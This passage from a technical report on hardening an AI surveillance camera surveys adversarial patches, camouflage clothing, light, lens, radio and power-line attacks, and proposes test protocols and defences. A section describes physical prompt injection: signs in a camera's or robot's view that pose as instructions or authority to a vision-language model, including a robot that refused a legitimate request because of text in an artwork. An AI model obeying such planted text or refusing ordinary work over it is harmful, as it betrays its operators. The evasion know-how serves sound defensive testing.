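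In some settings, patches designed on one model rarely fool another. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) examines cameras that recognise goods in a shop without staff. In one set of its transfer tests, patches succeeded at most 4.4 percent of the time, even for the three objects that were easiest to imitate. The success rate rose clearly when the attacker collected the shop model's detections, trained a copy on them and designed the patches on that copy.

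An attacker who can read confidence scores can design a patch without a copy of the model. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' program, PatchBandit, tries small random changes to a patch, keeps those that lower the score and enlarges the patch when it stops making progress. An object counted as suppressed if its confidence fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. PatchBandit suppressed the main object in 77.5 percent of pictures on YOLOv5, 89.7 percent on Faster R-CNN and 59.1 percent on YOLOS, a newer type of detector.

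The paper gives the median number of queries on YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one place and 49 in another. At 15 frames a second, the example camera would process even the larger number in 72 seconds. A stranger could not run these queries from the street, because the camera sends out alerts and not scores, but someone with an opened unit might be able to.

PatchBandit is less of a threat to a camera on a pole than it would seem from these numbers. It designs a new patch for each picture, but a person walking past the camera has to wear the same patch in every frame. The median patch on YOLOv5 also covered 8.3 percent of the picture. In the example camera's 640×640 input, a square patch of that size would be 185 pixels wide, about nine times the height of a person who appears 20 pixels tall.

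PatchBandit's physical test was also very small, with one printed patch on bottles and four photographs taken from 40 to 54 centimetres away. The detector labelled the bottle a chair in one photograph and a television in another. In the other two, it still detected a bottle but put the bounding box in the wrong place.

The example camera's model is quantised, and the rounding makes its score change in steps, so an attacker cannot easily compute which way to adjust each pixel. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by first training an ordinary model to imitate the quantised one, using 50,000 queries, or about 56 minutes at 15 a second. Adversarial examples made on the imitation worked equally well on 8-bit hardware and on full-precision models. The paper also says that the attack is weaker on full-precision models. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but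 both mean that the 8-bit hardware was vulnerable.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that patches keep working at several levels of precision. Its tests used image classifiers rather than detectors. A patch made on one network fooled a larger network of the same family 84.2 percent of the time and a network of a different design 78.8 percent of the time. Quantisation should not count as a defence unless a test on the actual device shows that it works.

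### Patterns on clothing

A pattern can affect the model only if it is large enough in the picture. Yan and colleagues tested TriPatch as a 24-centimetre square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each setting, and report high success. But if a person 1.7 metres tall is 20 pixels high in the example camera's input, a patch that size would be less than 3 pixels wide, leaving almost none of the pattern visible. If the camera hangs four metres above the ground, a patch on someone's chest never comes within 1.5 metres of it.

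Clothing covered entirely in a pattern avoids part of this problem and works from more sides. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, build such clothing from many small tiles that look like ordinary camouflage. Their design program uses a 3D model of the scene to vary the viewpoint, size, lighting and background. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports a harder test, against detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Researchers photographed volunteers wearing the clothing in groups of two to four, from all sides and at 2 to 15 metres. Other volunteers wore ordinary and random-pattern clothing for comparison. The adversarial clothing evaded several detectors.

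An experiment with thermal cameras shows why such comparisons are necessary. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), the detector YOLOv9 missed people in adversarial clothing 80.1 percent of the time indoors and 76.9 percent outdoors. It missed people in clothing with a random pattern 26.5 and 23.0 percent of the time, and people in ordinary clothing 7.1 and 8.4 percent. Without the random pattern for comparison, the adversarial design would have appeared to raise the indoor miss rate by more than 70 points, although about 20 of those came from wearing any such pattern. Because these figures are for thermal images, they do not predict how well a printed shirt works on an ordinary camera.

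### Patterns people have tried on working cameras

Security researcher Bill Swearingen runs noRecognition, a project that generates adversarial patterns with AI. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports his claim to have run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source detection programs he tried. In the most prominent attempt so far, in August 2026, he and the video channel Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock Safety camera at the Def Con security conference. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, but Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) notes that it was a single test.

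Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gave a fuller account in September. It reported that the camera detected the bare car with more than 90 percent confidence and still detected it when the pattern covered only the body. At some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

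This is evidence that a commercial camera can miss a car, but it does not show that the adversarial design was responsible. Windows help make a car recognizable, and the reports mention no trial with plain film over the body and glass. Swearingen also says the Flock camera takes a picture only when its confidence is at least 75 percent. If so, the pattern had to lower the score by only about 15 points, whereas the example camera's threshold of 0.25 would require a drop of more than 65 points.

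The evidence for clothing is similar. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration of a patterned shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. Each time Koebler held the shirt in front of himself, the box marked "PERSON" disappeared from the screen. The camera was Weckert's own and ran YOLO, the family of public detectors he had used to develop the pattern. He made the shirt in response to police cameras at a Berlin underground station, but he cannot say whether it works there because the police have not said which software the cameras use. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, and Koebler writes that many older designs by other artists no longer work.

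The evidence for number plates is weaker still. Benn Jordan, who also examined Flock's cameras, made a clear sticker that, according to Carscoops, leaves a plate readable to people but interferes with the software that reads it. The article gives no success rate, distance or number of trials. Even if the sticker makes the software misread the plate, the camera may still report the car, because detecting a vehicle is a separate task. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that people are trying physical barriers and AI-made patterns to avoid Flock's network, which suggests there is demand for such products whether or not they work.

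### A test protocol for the example camera

The test should use a production camera with its normal lens, image processing, compiled model and threshold, mounted at its real height. Testing the full-precision model on a laptop leaves out the rounding, cropping and resizing that could make the pattern fail. The tester still needs that model to design the white-box patch, because it provides usable gradients. A development version of the firmware can record confidence scores to help explain failures, but the result should depend on whether the normal firmware raises an alert.

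Each volunteer walks the same route in five outfits:

| What the volunteer wears | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | How often the camera misses people anyway |
| Plain paper or fabric of the same size and average colour | The effect of covering part of the body |
| A random pattern in the same colours as the patch | The effect of any busy pattern |
| A patch designed on the camera's own model | What an attacker with a stolen copy could do |
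| A patch designed on several public detectors together | What an attacker without a copy could do |

The tester should make each pattern both as a chest-sized patch and as full clothing, and use the stronger version for the main test. Showing the patterns on a flat screen is a quicker way to choose among many candidates. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used a screen to make its tests repeatable. The final test needs printed material, because a screen emits light and does not crease.

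The route should begin beyond the distance at which the camera normally first detects a person and end as close as the mounting allows. Some walks should go towards the camera, some away from it and some across its view. The tester should record the person's height in pixels along the way, so that the results also apply to cameras mounted elsewhere. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that evaluations of patches remain too limited and should vary the scene systematically, so the tester should repeat some of the tests against a second background.

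The tests need to cover at least midday, dusk and night lighting. Wang and colleagues used a light meter to keep their tests between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, and a tester can use one to record the light level. If the camera uses an infrared lamp at night, the night test is essential because inks that differ in daylight can look alike in infrared.

One walk counts as one result. If the camera raises an alert at any point, the pattern has failed, even if it worked in 149 of 150 frames. Each walk must start with an empty view and at least five seconds after the last alert, so that the camera can raise a new one.

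Sixty walks per outfit and lighting condition is a reasonable minimum. If the model detects the person in all 60, the true miss rate is probably below 5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That holds only if the walks are reasonably independent, so ten walks by each of six people are better than 60 by one person. Testing five outfits in three lighting conditions takes 900 walks, or 15 hours at one walk a minute.

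Suppose the white-box patch hides volunteers in 12 of 60 walks (20 percent) and plain paper hides them in 2 (3 percent). The maker should report both rates, since the 17-point difference is the effect of the pattern. If plain paper also hid people in 12 walks, the camera would have a more basic problem detecting partly covered people, and anyone carrying a large box might pass unseen.

Appearing attacks need a separate test, which requires no volunteers. The tester hangs a poster designed to look like a person to the model in an otherwise empty view, leaves it there from morning to evening and counts the false alerts. Twelve hours at 15 frames a second produces 648,000 frames that could trigger a false alert, and the moving sun and shadows make them more varied than frames from a short test. The tester also hangs a plain poster and a random one as controls, each for a day in similar weather.

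The maker should set the acceptable rates before the first walk and repeat the test with newly designed patches whenever the model, the threshold or the image processing changes. A new model may resist the old patches and still fail against patches made for it.

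## Testing attacks on the lens, the sensor and the wiring

A patterned shirt can cause the model to make a mistake even when the camera's image is accurate. An attacker can also distort the image by changing the light on the scene, marking the lens or disturbing the electrical signal that carries the image. Firmware signature checks do not detect these attacks, because the camera is still running the genuine code and model.

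An attacker who can reach the camera with a ladder could simply cover it, so tampering with the picture is worth the trouble only if the operator doesn't notice. Covering the camera makes every frame black, which a simple check can report, but a camera with stripes in its picture stays online and sends ordinary status messages. Because it otherwise transmits only alerts, nobody may look at its pictures for weeks.

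### Projectors and lasers

A projector can put an adversarial pattern on a wall or a person and leave nothing behind. The surface changes the projected colours, so the attacker first has to learn how the pattern will look to the camera. *VIPA* (2026) fits a simulation of the projector and the scene in 20,000 steps. It then searches for a pattern that fools image classifiers from several camera positions, which would matter where two cameras' views overlap.

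Daylight is the main obstacle to projector attacks. A 3,000-lumen projector that covers two square metres adds 1,500 lux. The traffic-sign tests on the car park roof took place in 25,000 to 30,000 lux, so the projector would brighten the scene by only 5 or 6 percent. Under a street lamp that gives 20 lux, it would supply nearly all the light. *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses reflected light instead. Sunlight reflected from a mirror gets brighter as daylight increases, but the attacker has to keep adjusting the mirror as the sun moves.

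The projector would have to follow someone walking past the example camera through every frame to hide them, but it could cause a false alarm in a single frame. A photograph of a person projected onto a wall at night would probably do this without any adversarial design, so the tester should try one before spending time on optimised patterns.

Researchers have also made adversarial examples with laser beams, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). An attacker on the street would have difficulty holding a beam steady on a small lens several metres up.

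Lasers work against motion sensors from much farther away. Many battery cameras sleep until an infrared sensor detects a warm moving object. In *PhantomMotion*, He, Huang and Fang (2026) moved a laser across surfaces in view, warming one spot after another to about body temperature, and monitored the camera's Wi-Fi traffic to learn when it woke. The attack triggered all 18 products they tested, in 12.8 seconds on average, and worked from up to 120 metres. Repeated triggering emptied the batteries of 15 cameras in roughly 5 to 16 hours. The example camera runs its model continuously and has no such sensor, but a maker who adds one to save power should repeat this test.

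### Flickering lamps

Most cheap sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads one row of pixels after another. Suppose the example camera takes 30 milliseconds to read its 1,520 rows. A lamp that flashes 1,000 times a second completes 30 flashes in that time, so some rows are exposed while the lamp is on and others while it is off. The picture contains 30 pairs of bright and dark bands, each pair about 50 rows high, while a person in the street sees a steady light. After the software shrinks the picture for the model, each pair is about 21 pixels high, roughly the height of a distant person in the picture.

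*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) used this effect to make a classifier give a chosen label, with success rates of up to 84 percent. A moving target is harder because the bands must fall in the same place in frame after frame. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adjusts the timing of the lamps to the camera and to the car's movement.

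The attack needs a short exposure. If each row collects light for 10 milliseconds, it averages ten complete flashes from a lamp flashing 1,000 times a second, and the bands disappear. Cameras use short exposures in bright daylight, when the sun overwhelms the lamp, and long ones at night. The attack probably works best at dusk or under bright artificial light, so the tester should sweep a lamp from 100 to several thousand flashes a second in those conditions. A sensor with a global shutter exposes all its rows at once and shows no bands.

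### Stickers, film and scratches on the lens

A lens cannot focus on something that touches it, so a small dot on the glass becomes a blurred, translucent blob in every picture. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker of dots that made a classifier label a keyboard as a computer mouse from most distances and angles. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* reports that an attack using a coloured film in front of the lens succeeded 80.8 percent of the time indoors and 86.7 percent outdoors. Tiliwalidi (2023) extends this kind of attack to object detectors and reports that it transfers well between models.

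An attacker can also scratch the lens or its protective cover so that lights in the scene produce streaks, whose position and angle depend on the scratch. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses such streaks to distort a model's distance estimates. The example camera does not estimate distance, but headlights shining on a scratched cover could still disturb its detector.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, point out that such attacks involve a trade-off, because the mark has to change the picture enough to fool the model but not so much that the picture is visibly degraded. This constraint protects a camera whose pictures someone watches, but is little help for one that sends only text.

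Film on the lens is probably the most practical attack on the imaging process for a camera on a pole. It costs a few dollars, takes one visit with a ladder, and works on everyone who walks past until someone removes it. The tester should repeat the walking test with several colours of film, a dot pattern designed using the camera's own model, and clear film as the control.

### Radio interference

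The cable between the sensor and the processor can pick up radio signals like an antenna. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, transmitted at 25 to 100 MHz beside a Raspberry Pi camera. Some pixels took on false values and some rows never arrived. The colour filters alternate between rows, so a lost row also makes the processor mistake blue-and-green rows for red-and-green ones, which puts strips of false colour across the picture.

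With a 3-watt transmitter, the strips were visible at 5 centimetres and gone at 20. If the signal weakens with the square of the distance, an attacker 4 metres away would need 80² times the power, or about 19 kilowatts, to match the effect at 5 centimetres. A directional antenna would reduce that figure, but it would be very large at these wavelengths of 3 to 12 metres, so it would be easier to lift a small antenna to the camera on a stick.

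In *SoK*, a review of more than 80 studies of electromagnetic attacks and defences, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) say that metal cases and good grounding generally make such attacks harder. They also distinguish disrupting a device from controlling it, which takes precise timing and signal strength. They identify a lack of methods for checking what an injected signal has done. An attacker would have little way to check this on the example camera, because nobody outside can see its pictures.

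Sellers of electronics generally have to show that their products tolerate ordinary interference. Zhang and colleagues warn that compliant devices are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and propose a detector that uses the few columns of pixels many sensors already have under an opaque cover for calibrating black. Since no light reaches these pixels, a sudden spread in their values suggests interference.

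On a sensor with 4056×3040 pixels, the same number as the Hailo camera's, the detector had an equal error rate of 1.2 percent. This means that, at the setting where the two rates are equal, it misses 1.2 percent of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 1.2 percent of normal ones. At 1.3 million frames a day, the example camera would raise about 15,600 false alarms daily. Waiting for three suspicious frames in a row would reduce this to about two a day if the errors were independent, but they may well not be. The maker also has to confirm that its sensor gives the software access to the covered pixels. Most commercial sensors do not, so the researchers imitated covered pixels by covering ordinary ones.

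### Signals in the power supply

An attacker who reaches the power cable does not need to be near the lens. *CamPI* (2026), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, describes how to create an adversarial example by adding a signal to a camera's power supply. Papernotes' *CamPI*, a summary of the paper, explains the mechanism. The signal disturbs the circuits that read the sensor. A converter then measures the pixel voltages at a fixed rate, too slowly to follow the signal, so the disturbance appears at a much lower frequency:

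f_alias = |f_c − k × f_s|

Here f_c is the injected frequency, f_s is the converter's sampling rate, and k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. If a converter makes 74 million measurements a second and the injected signal is at 149 MHz, k is 2 and the disturbance appears at 1 MHz, repeating every 74 pixels. If each row takes 1,480 measurements, it holds exactly 20 cycles, so every row starts at the same point in the cycle and the stripes are vertical. Raising the injected frequency by 2.5 kHz puts 20.05 cycles in each row, so each row is offset from the one above by a twentieth of a cycle and the stripes slant.

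The attacker can also vary the signal's strength while the camera reads the picture, which draws a rough shape on top of the stripes. The timing must match the camera's frame and row rates exactly, or the shape drifts across the picture.

To choose the signal, the researchers built a simulation that calculates the stripes for any frequency, strength and phase. With a copy of the model, their program minimises

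‖δ‖² + c × max(Z_y − Z_other, −κ)

where δ is the change to the picture, Z_y is the model's score for the correct label and Z_other is its highest score for any other label. The first term keeps the stripes faint. The second falls as a wrong label overtakes the correct one, and stops falling once the wrong label leads by κ. The weight c sets how much visible damage the attacker accepts. Without a copy of the model, the program tries a population of signals, keeps the best and combines them into new ones. In both cases it averages over shifts, rotations and brightness changes, as the patch programs do.

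| Test | With a copy of the model | Without a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, seven classifiers | 79.1% at c = 10, 95.5% at c = 100, 96.8% at c = 10,000 | 89.7% |
| Simulation for the physical test | 98% | 85% |
| Real camera, 100 images | 92% | 82% |

These rates are limited evidence that the attack can hide a person, because it counts as a success whenever the predicted label changes. In one published example, the label changes from "analogue clock" to "wall clock". According to Papernotes, the researchers did not test detectors.

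The camera in the physical test, a Hikvision DS-2CE56C3T, also differs from the example camera because it is an analogue model that sends its video down a cable to a recorder. The attack may also work on a camera with on-device vision, since its sensor still contains analogue circuits, but these results do not show that it does.

*CamPI* also reports stripes on six commercial cameras, at 143.7 to 150.9 MHz on the four with the common CMOS sensor. It lists one model twice, at 150.9 and 148.2 MHz. An attacker who practised on a second-hand camera of the same model might therefore have to retune the signal at the pole without seeing the picture.

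The physical test used a USRP B210, a programmable radio that costs about $2,100 according to an equipment list quoted by forum user tavu. The attacker also needs an amplifier, a coupler to feed the signal into the cable, and access to the power line. Papernotes reports that the attack stayed stable over 5 to 10 metres of cable.

In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack on an object detector, YOLOv8, by injecting a signal into the ground wire that the camera shared with other equipment. The voltages on the live and ground wires rose and fell together, so there was no difference between them for the voltage regulator to remove. The ground wire then radiated the signal into the camera's analogue video line. On eight surveillance cameras, YOLOv8 failed in 75.5 to 100 percent of frames, and the attack worked over 15 metres of wiring. At a 75.5 percent failure rate,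 the example camera would still detect a person in about 37 of the 150 frames of a ten-second walk and raise an alert, but at 100 percent it would raise none.

The team used a laboratory copy of a household power network and signals of 120 to 310 volts peak-to-peak. The example camera has no long analogue video line, so this version of the attack is probably much weaker against it.

The risk depends on how the camera gets its power. A solar panel and battery at the top of the pole leave no wiring within reach, while an unlocked cabinet at the bottom gives an attacker the access these experiments needed. *CamPI* suggests filtering the power supply, and Jiang and colleagues suggest a common-mode choke, a coil that blocks signals travelling in the same direction in both wires.

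A commercial test laboratory can inject signals into the power cable. The usual test range ends at 80 MHz. The maker should ask the laboratory to extend it to at least 155 MHz and to use stronger signals than the standard requires. The camera should pass only if it detects a volunteer throughout the test, since a camera can stay online while detecting no one.

### Authenticating the link between sensor and processor

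Someone who opens the camera can cut the sensor cable and feed in recorded video of an empty street. Heiland and Bindner did something similar when they replaced a device's processor with a laptop. PlaxidityX's *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* describes a related test on a production rear-view camera for cars, in which a second computer on the camera's network injected false data.

Link authentication can stop such substitutions. The factory gives the sensor and the processor a shared secret key, different for every camera. For each frame, the sensor uses the key to compute a short tag from the pixels and a frame number. The processor repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the tags differ. The frame number prevents an attacker from replaying old footage with valid tags. To compute the tags, the sensor has to process every pixel, which is about 460 megabits per second at 2028×1520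 pixels, 10 bits per pixel and 15 frames a second. The maker therefore has to choose a sensor with this function built in.

The check also catches radio interference that changes data on the digital cable. It does not restore the corrupted frames, so an attacker who corrupts every frame still blinds the camera. The firmware must report consecutive rejected frames as a fault.

Authentication protects the picture only after the sensor computes the tag. Projected light, flicker and film on the lens change the picture before then, so the sensor puts a valid tag on a false picture. Interference in the sensor's analogue circuits has the same effect, and *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that it escapes digital integrity checks. Stripes from the power supply would probably escape them too.

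### Signs that a model reads as instructions

Some newer cameras use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. An operator can ask it whether anyone is climbing the fence instead of training a new detector. But the model converts the picture and the question into sequences of numbers and processes them together, so it may treat writing in the scene as an instruction. In an attack called physical prompt injection, a stranger places text in the camera's view to try to command the model, which requires no inbound connection.

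Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this kind of attack on a robot that sorts objects. They wrote 20 texts of four kinds: indirect signs, new definitions of the task, false claims of authority, and instructions that conflict with the user's. They tested each text in three arrangements of the scene and with three wordings of the user's command, for a total of 180 combinations. Signs that people could easily read misled the robot. Three simple defences substantially reduced the risk: a warning in the model's instructions, a second checking step, and masking text in the picture.

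A camera that masks all text would make other errors, because it would miss warning signs and the names on delivery vans. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm controlled by the model GPT-4o. When asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, it ignored a handwritten note saying that the paint was still wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because of an artwork containing the words "stop look around". These two demonstrations give no error rate, but they show that the same system can ignore a relevant warning and also obey irrelevant text.

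The attacker does not need to know the operator's question. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies wearable cameras, assumes that the attacker knows only the type of scene and chooses the text that works best on average over the likely questions. The likely questions for a camera above a car park are not hard to guess.

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) added instructions to pictures of a tiger and found that larger models were more likely to follow them. The small models that fit on a camera may be safer for now because they follow instructions poorly, but this protection will shrink as they improve.

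The writing also has to be legible. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) examines how font size, blur, rotation and contrast affect such attacks. If a person 1.7 metres tall appears 20 pixels high, a letter has to be 85 centimetres tall to appear 10 pixels high. Closer to the camera, where the same person appears 200 pixels high, the letter only has to be 8.5 centimetres tall, so the text fits on a hand-held poster.

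The example camera's detector outputs only boxes and scores, so it cannot follow an instruction. If the maker replaces it with a vision-language model, the tester should test the model with a set of signs like those of Samarakoon and colleagues, using a blank sign and one with harmless text as controls. The consequences also depend on what the model's answer can trigger, since unlocking a gate is more serious than giving a wrong description.

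### Which attacks are plausible on the pole

The costs below are rough estimates for equipment, apart from the price of the radio.

| Attack | Access and distance | Cost | Plausible against the example camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected light | A clear line to the scene, within tens of metres | Hundreds of dollars | Yes for false alarms at night; hard for hiding a moving person |
| Laser on a motion sensor's field of view | A clear line to a surface in view, up to 120 m | Hundreds of dollars | No, it has no such sensor |
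| Flickering lamp | A lamp close enough to light the target | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Only in narrow lighting conditions |
| Film or sticker on the lens | Hands on the lens | A few dollars | Yes, with a ladder |
| Radio interference | Under 20 cm at 3 watts | Thousands of dollars | Barely, since the attacker could cover the lens instead |
| Power-supply signal | The power wiring, over 10 to 15 m of cable in tests | About $2,100 plus an amplifier and coupler | Possible if the wiring is within reach, but unproven on this type of camera |
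| Written instructions | A place in view, close enough for legible letters | The price of a poster | No, unless a vision-language model replaces the detector |

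## Hardening the vision system

If the camera fails the walking test, the maker can change how the software uses the model's output, retrain the model, clean up each picture before detection or add hardware. Processing time is the tightest limit. At 15 frames a second, the example camera's model takes 65 of the 66.7 milliseconds available for each frame, so running it twice per frame would halve the frame rate.

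### Judging the whole event

The easiest change is to have the alert rule combine detections across frames. With a per-frame threshold of 0.25, a pattern that holds the score at 0.20 hides its wearer for a ten-second walk, even though 150 consecutive faint detections along a walking route are strong evidence of a person.

The software can use this evidence by tracking each box from frame to frame and adding up its scores over the last 15 frames. Suppose it raises an alert when the total exceeds 1. At 0.20 a frame, the total reaches 1.2 after six frames, or 0.4 seconds. To stay hidden, the wearer must keep the average score below about 0.067. A false person projected for a single frame no longer causes an alert, because no score can be higher than 1. The maker should set the limit using recordings of empty scenes, since a bush that scores 0.08 all day would total 1.2 and cause a permanent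 alert.

A rule that raises an alert only when the number of people rises from zero has another weakness. If someone hangs up a poster that the model reports as a person, the count stays at one. A real person who then arrives raises it to two, which triggers no alert, so the appearing attack has hidden them. The camera should instead raise an alert for each new person and, like the cars that stored the locations of signs, remember that person until they leave the view.

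Movement is evidence that does not depend on the model. The software can compare each frame with a slowly updated picture of the empty scene and mark the regions that differ. Someone crossing the street in a patterned coat still appears as a moving, person-sized region, even with coloured film on the lens. Dogs, headlights and branches also move, so movement alone is a poor reason for an alert. But if a person-sized region crosses the view and the model detects nothing there, the event is worth checking.

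### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, with the correct answers, to the training data. The aim is to find

min_θ E[ max_p L(f_θ(x ⊕ p), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ(x ⊕ p) is its output for photograph x with patch p pasted on, y is the correct answer and L measures the error. The inner part searches for the patch that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The program has to keep alternating between the two, because a patch that no longer works tells it little about the next one. If it takes ten steps to improve each patch, training takes about eleven times as long as usual. The finished model runs as fast as before.

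Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed an adversarial pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them. An ordinary Faster R-CNN detector missed the wearer in 96.1 percent of frames, while an adversarially trained version missed the wearer in 5.5 percent. But when the researchers designed new clothes to fool the adversarially trained version, it missed the wearer in 76.6 percent of frames.

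That detector was trained on faint changes to whole pictures, and the researchers knew of no adversarial training method designed for detectors facing physical attacks. Training on full-body patterns might work better, but the maker would have to test it. The trained detector also did worse as the wearer moved away, probably because it is weaker on small objects. Since distant people are 20 pixels tall in the example camera's input, the maker should check that training has not shortened the range at which the camera detects people in ordinary clothes.

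### What quantisation does to robustness

Quantisation gives good protection against faint changes to every pixel, but this attack hardly matters on the street. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports tests in which such changes reduced a full-precision classifier's accuracy to 8.0 percent. A version trained with simulated rounding kept 58.6 percent accuracy, while one rounded only after training kept 15.5 percent, so even here the benefit depended heavily on how the model was quantised.

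The results for patches vary much more. On one network, converting the model to 8 bits reduced a patch's success rate only from 86.4 to 84.0 percent. On another, with a different patch, the rate fell from 95.8 to 41.8 percent. The paper's summary reports success above 70 percent even at 2 bits, but its own 2-bit results on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, range from 50 to 66 percent. A maker cannot tell from these numbers how well a patch would work on its own model. The numbers may also overstate the protection from quantisation, because the researchers designed the patches on full-precision models, whereas an attacker with a stolen camera can design them for the 8-bit model.

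Rounding can also undo some of the benefit of adversarial training. In the same paper, training on patches reduced an attack's success rate from 88.2 to 40.4 percent at full precision. Rounding the trained model raised the success rate to 45.4 percent, and patches designed for a 4-bit model succeeded against the rounded version 75.2 percent of the time. The maker should therefore simulate the rounding during adversarial training and run the walking test on the compiled 8-bit model.

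### Finding and masking the pattern

Some defences look for suspicious regions and blur or cover them before the model runs. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, describe one designed for small devices. It needs no retraining and works in three stages:

1. A moving window cuts the picture into pieces about 50 pixels wide.
2. The software calculates how strongly the pixel values in each piece depend on those in the neighbouring pieces, which is unusually strong in adversarial patches. A set of decision trees then picks out the most unusual 1 percent of pieces.
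3. The software rebuilds those pieces from their main components, keeping 85 to 90 percent of the information. This weakens the pattern.

PatchBlock runs on the main processor while a graphics chip runs the model. The researchers tested it on a laptop and two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for running AI on devices. On the laptop, a patch reduced one image classifier's accuracy from 83.9 percent to zero, and PatchBlock restored it to 77.9 percent. Two other classifiers recovered to 62.1 and 68.7 percent. In person-detection tests with YOLOv4, accuracy under attack was 14.3 percent on one set of photographs and 17.1 percent on another. With PatchBlock, average precision was 92.9 and 100 percent.

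The person-detection results are less reliable than they appear. Accuracy and average precision are different measures, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. The figures of 14.3 and 92.9 percent also match 2 and 13 out of 14, which suggests a very small test. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but it reports results only for standard patches, not for patches designed to get past PatchBlock.

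PatchBlock is too slow to run on every frame from the example camera. On the smaller Jetson board, it added 0.32 seconds to a picture 224 pixels wide and 1.38 seconds to one 416 pixels wide. The example camera captures 21 frames in 1.38 seconds, although the paper calls the delay feasible for real-time use. The camera's 640-pixel input has 2.4 times as many pixels as the larger picture, so the delay would probably exceed 3 seconds on similar hardware. Processing pictures in batches, as in the paper, keeps both processors busy but does not remove the delay.

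In the example camera's images, a piece 50 pixels wide would contain all of a person 20 pixels tall, so weakening the pattern would blur the person too.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues tested the adversarially trained detector alongside eight other defences, most of which clean the picture or limit extreme values inside the model. For their strongest clothes, they designed one pattern to fool three detectors at once: the ordinary one, the adversarially trained one and one protected by a method called FNC. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each version of the detector missed the wearer.

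| Defence | Clothes designed on the ordinary detector | Clothes designed on three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD, which masks regions with unusually varied pixels | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| UDF, which adds a trained frame to the picture | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| LGS, which weakens sharp contrasts | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| Jedi, which finds and repaints regions with unusually varied pixels | 78.9 | 87.5 |
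| APE, which limits unusual values inside the model | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| SAC, which uses a trained patch finder | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard, which uses a trained patch finder | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| FNC, which limits large values inside the model | 95.3 | 98.4 |

Three of the defences looked useful against the first set of clothes, but none kept the miss rate below 64 percent against the second. The design program had used only two of the nine defences, so the clothes beat the other seven without being adapted to them. The two patch finders performed exactly like the undefended detector, probably because they look for a patch on a person and the pattern covered nearly the whole person.

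Size seems to explain much of this. In a separate test on stored pictures, FNC still helped against patches of the usual size, but it made no difference against patches that were one and a half times as wide and designed with FNC in place. Tests on stored pictures can also mislead. Jedi scored best of the nine against the second set of clothes in simulation, but came fifth on film.

These rates do not translate directly into missed alerts. A frame counted as missed if no box with a confidence above 0.5 fitted the person well, whereas the example camera accepts a box at 0.25, even if it is poorly placed. The wearers also turned in a circle, and most defences worked best from the side, where less of the pattern was visible. At a miss rate of 65 percent, the person is still detected in about one frame in three, which would be enough for an alert. From the front, though, the clothes hid the wearer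 in more than 80 percent of frames against every defence, and an intruder can walk straight towards the camera.

Anyone who opens one camera gets both the model and its defence. The program that generates the white-box outfit for the walking test must therefore include the new defence. If the maker reuses the patch from the first round of tests, it may measure something like the 5.5 percent in the table when the true risk is closer to 76.6 percent.

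### A defence with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result on certain pictures, whatever the pattern and however much the attacker knows. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, describe one that works with any object detector:

1. Divide the picture with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side and run the detector. Then black out the other side instead and run it again. This takes 120 runs.
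3. Run the detector once on the full picture.
4. Discard a box from a masked picture if more than 60 percent of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full picture, because it is probably a duplicate. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap, and report them together with the boxes from the full picture.

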